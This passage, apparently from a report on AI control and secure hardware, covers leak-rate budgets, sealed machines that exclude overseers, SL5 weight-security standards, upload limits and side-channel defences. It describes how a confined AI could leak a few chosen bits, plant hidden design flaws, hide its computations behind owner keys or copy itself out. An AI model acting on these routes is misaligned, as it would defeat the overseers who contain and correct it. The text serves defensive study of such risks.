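If restoration is possible, overseers can give a tenant a lot of freedom inside the machine and concentrate on the listed routes, mainly the answers people read. If it is possible only within a bound, the length of a run also matters. Suppose a machine can leak at most 0.001 bits an hour and overseers wipe its memory after ten hours, so one run can leak at most 0.01 bits. If a thousand runs learn the same fact, together they could leak up to ten bits, which is more than enough to reveal a yes-or-no fact, so overseers would also have to limit how many runs learn it.

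Any change an administrator makes could invalidate the proof or the measurements. If an AI makes 500 changes a day and a careful review takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all would occupy about 21 people full-time, or 42 if two people must approve each change. It would take less work to prove the machine secure for every setting within a range and let the AI choose settings inside it. People would then review only changes that go outside the range, and a component that the AI can't reconfigure would enforce the limits.

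A designer does its work before there is a machine to measure, so overseers depend heavily on its account of the physics.

### Sealing a machine against its overseers

A closed world that keeps attackers out can also keep overseers out. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Cowork, a desktop product whose first version ran Claude inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Corporate security teams asked why their monitoring software couldn't see inside. The isolation that contained Claude also blocked that software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

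Secure hardware creates the same difficulty, because encrypted memory hides data from an inspector's probe as well as a thief's, and an enclosure that erases its keys when cut open will do so for an inspector too. Overseers can ask for an inspection port, but the port is another route out of the machine, and whoever reads its log becomes part of the system that has to be secure. A log of one megabyte a day carries eight million bits daily, whereas the shielded radio channel in the earlier example carried 45 bits a year.

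Davidad proposes dividing control of FlexHEG, a design for tamper-resistant AI chips, between the chip's owner and a governing authority. The owner could trust that nobody else reads or alters its data. The authority would control only availability, by setting public rules about which computations may run. New rules could arrive over the chip's one-way link as often as every ten minutes, so the authority could stop a computation without being able to spy on it.

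This arrangement suits a government that regulates a company. It is less useful to overseers who want to know what an AI is planning, because the power to stop a computation does not let them read it. To read it, they also need the owner's access. If the AI holds the owner's keys, the chip prevents the overseers from reading the AI's computations.

An AI that writes the physical model of a machine knows which effects it considered and which it left out, while overseers see only the finished list. The skill that helps an honest AI make the list more complete would also help a dishonest one make a deliberate omission harder to find. Even if a superintelligence could restore the closed world, people would need a reason to trust that particular AI, or someone able to check its work, before giving it the job.

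### Safeguards and what they rest on

Researchers and engineers have proposed several safeguards that would let people use an AI's work without relying entirely on its honesty.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| People write the specification | A valid proof of the wrong property | People can state what they want and understand the formal version |
| Small, independent proof checkers | False proofs | The checkers are correct and run on machines the AI did not build |
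| Separate designers and inspectors | A designer that approves its own hidden flaw | The inspectors are skilled enough and do not share the designer's aims |
| Keys and power under human control | An AI that keeps running or decrypts data against people's wishes | People keep physical custody and notice trouble in time |
| Physical inspection | A machine that differs from its design | Independent instruments, random samples and a design simple enough to examine |
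| Logged changes | A secure machine that gradually becomes insecure | The AI can't alter the log, and someone competent reads it |

Overseers would need to combine these safeguards, because the first two cover only the design and physical inspection checks only whether the machine matches that design.

Separating designers from inspectors is difficult if only an AI can understand the design. A copy of the designer would tend to overlook the same flaws and might share its aims. An AI from another developer would be a better inspector, although similar training could still lead both AIs to miss the same flaws. Overseers could measure an inspector's skill by planting known flaws in a design and counting how many it reports, but this test would not measure its loyalty.

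Human approval also becomes less reliable when it is requested often. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests, and that they paid less attention as the requests accumulated. The high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness, since most requests were probably harmless. When the company put the agent in a sandbox with fixed limits, requests fell by 84 per cent. Overseers of hardware could use fixed limits for routine work and save their attention for the few changes that could break the proof.

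*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI data centres, requires two authorised people to approve critical operations on a model's weights. An operator can enforce this cryptographically by encrypting a key with a one-time pad, then giving the encrypted key to one person and the pad to the other. Controlling the power supply is simpler, but cutting the power can't recall a message that has already left the machine.

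Logs are most useful when nobody can rewrite them later. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that a data centre's operator commit to its records in advance. Inspectors then choose some at random and repeat the computations on several different kinds of trusted computer. If they repeat 0.1 per cent of the computations, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one false record when there are 1,000, and a more than 99.99 per cent chance when there are 10,000. They would probably miss a single false record. Sampling therefore works well against a large secret training run, but overseers should check every change to the security hardware.

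### Security levels for model weights

Current standards focus on human attackers who want to steal a model's weights. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* proposed five security levels. The highest, SL5, is for systems that could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. According to SecurityWeek, RAND believed it was not yet feasible to protect internet-connected models from such attackers, and that the necessary measures could take five years.

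The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026, turns this level into engineering requirements. Its attacker in scope is the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge, who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft, wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The present version covers measures that take years to prepare:

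- The whole network for developing and running the protected models is air-gapped.
- Smaller "Weight Enclaves" inside it hold the weights, run only tested and signed software, and have a hardware limit on how fast data can leave.
- The rooms have shielding, filtered power and no wireless devices.
- Only people with the highest clearance may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times.
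- Inspectors examine critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.
- Links between sites pass through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers.

The draft's threat model also includes misaligned AI as an insider threat that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. According to the draft, defences against states overlap substantially with defences against such an AI, but this version includes no measures specific to it. The design treats AI mainly as a user of the hardware. AI models may write and run experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, but the code that handles the weights must first pass testing.

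Secrecy can conflict with oversight. For example, one suggestion in the draft is that an operator could save bandwidth by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Anyone who wanted to monitor the reasoning would then have to do so inside the enclave.

It is unclear whether private companies can vet staff well enough, or whether anyone can reliably detect data designed to corrupt an AI system. Current AI chips also fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on the host computer's processor. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies bear the cost of SL5 while much of the benefit goes to society, and that some of the protection, such as counterintelligence, can come only from governments.

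A system with fewer functions is easier to secure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities that only run trained models. They combine strict partitions, one-way data links and formal methods, and RAND says operators can build them today with proven technology. Because these facilities have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response rather than general use. The fixed software also leaves little for an AI administrator to change.

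Government standards are at an earlier stage. A workshop agenda from NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for the less demanding SL3, and a framework for data-centre security from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards.

### Why Anthropic's research clusters have no true air gap

Research is harder to isolate than a fixed service. A talk at SCALE (2026), a Linux conference, covered how everyday needs such as updates and monitoring gradually reconnect air-gapped networks.

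Ziyad Edher, an infrastructure and security expert at Anthropic, addressed the same difficulty at BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference. In *So you think you can airgap? (No.)*, Edher (2026) considers a true air gap impractical for the company's research clusters because people work on them remotely. Anthropic's alternative is to limit outgoing data. The weights take up several terabytes, while legitimate traffic leaves at only megabytes per second, so a limit can slow a theft even if the company can't trust its own computing nodes. Rinberg also reports that Anthropic has adopted upload limits to protect its weights.

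Three terabytes would take about 35 days to leave at one megabyte per second, or three and a half days at ten. A thief would have to use the whole allowance the entire time, which gives defenders a good chance of noticing. But to prevent the theft for five years without relying on detection, the limit would have to be about 19 kilobytes per second.

Companies that serve many customers can't easily set the limit so low. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day. A limit that allowed this much output could also let someone steal a one-terabyte model in a day. If the company compressed the text to a tenth of its size, it could lower the limit by the same factor, and the theft would take ten days.

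An upload limit is a form of restoration within a bound, but it covers only one harm on one listed route. It protects model weights because they are large and would take a long time to upload. At one megabyte per second, a 256-bit key can be sent in a tiny fraction of a second, and a strategic AI may need to send only one well-chosen bit. Overseers who worry about the AI itself would still have to examine the outgoing data.

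### Hardware that lets others check

Governments and companies could also use secure hardware to check each other's AI projects. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that could report how much computation a training run used, prove which country they are in, or run only with a licence. They want these mechanisms to protect trade secrets and not be used for surveillance.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify compliance with many AI agreements without speculative technology, and with some using existing hardware. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing and usage records as available now. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's activity with 95 per cent accuracy, but no one has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as computation meters built into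 chips, are among the least mature.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers a data centre whose owner may cheat but wants to avoid being caught. Inspectors monitor the fibre-optic cables and try to close every other route for data. They accept a leak of a few kilobits per second rather than aim for perfect isolation. At five kilobits per second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years.

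The inspectors would put metal enclosures around groups of racks and filter the power lines. They would also jam stray radio signals, sometimes pausing the jammer to listen for hidden transmissions. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks worth $32 million, or less than 0.5 per cent. Inspection costs much more, since destructively examining ten racks would use up about $40 million of equipment, and the author is unsure whether even this would expose the best-hidden devices. The estimates come from three weeks of research, and nobody has built a prototype and attacked it.

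Under MIRI's scheme, the owner loses if inspectors catch a single violation, which reverses the attacker's usual advantage. This deters a state that has much to lose from exposure, but it may not deter a confined AI that values one successful message more than its own continued operation. The bandwidth limit of five kilobits per second would not help either, because it allows 432 million bits a day. The scheme is a promising way to detect secret training runs, but it would need far tighter limits to contain a superintelligence.

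### The case for accepting an AI's help

Refusing an AI's help is also risky, because it leaves the hardware open to thieves, saboteurs and rival AIs. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab. They also warn that data centres rely on Chinese components that could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage. Much of their evidence comes from interviews, so outsiders can't easily check it. But AISI's Zero Energy test also suggests human effort alone will not be enough for long.

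Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, expects AI to give defenders a permanent advantage. Clinton (2026) predicts that within two to five years software will stop shipping with security bugs, because advanced AI will check it during development. The advantage would reverse if an attacker stole the weights of the AI that checks the software. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this forecast because it sells such AI, but the argument about theft does not depend on the timing.

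A simple comparison shows what the decision depends on. Let h be the probability that an outsider breaks into a machine that people have secured, and a the probability if an AI has secured it. Let q be the probability that the AI plants a flaw, and r the probability that people catch the flaw. If an outside break-in does harm H and the AI's betrayal does harm K, accepting its help is better when

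aH + q(1 − r)K < hH

Suppose h is 30 per cent, a is 5 per cent, q is 10 per cent and r is 50 per cent. If the two harms are equal, the expected harm is 0.10H with the AI's help and 0.30H without it, so people should accept the help. If the AI's betrayal would be ten times as bad, the expected harm with its help rises to 0.55H and they should refuse. If they could also catch 90 per cent of planted flaws, it would fall to 0.15H and they should accept again. Nobody knows the real values, and for a superintelligence r could be close to zero.

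The chance of catching a flaw also varies with the task. People can accept an AI's proof because they can check it independently. They can also let an AI search for flaws in a machine that people designed, because they can test each flaw it reports. The AI might still withhold others. People have much less protection if the AI runs the factory or is the only inspector.

Concern about security could push companies towards the riskier tasks. Redwood Research reports that employees of AI companies often propose rewriting existing software in case attackers know of flaws in it. If AIs did the rewriting, the company would replace familiar code with a large amount of new code from a source it might not trust. Experience with ordinary software is also a reason for caution. Anthropic found that the established isolation software in its products had been dependable, while a component the company built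 itself had failed. If companies instead asked AIs to find flaws in established components, people could check more of the work.
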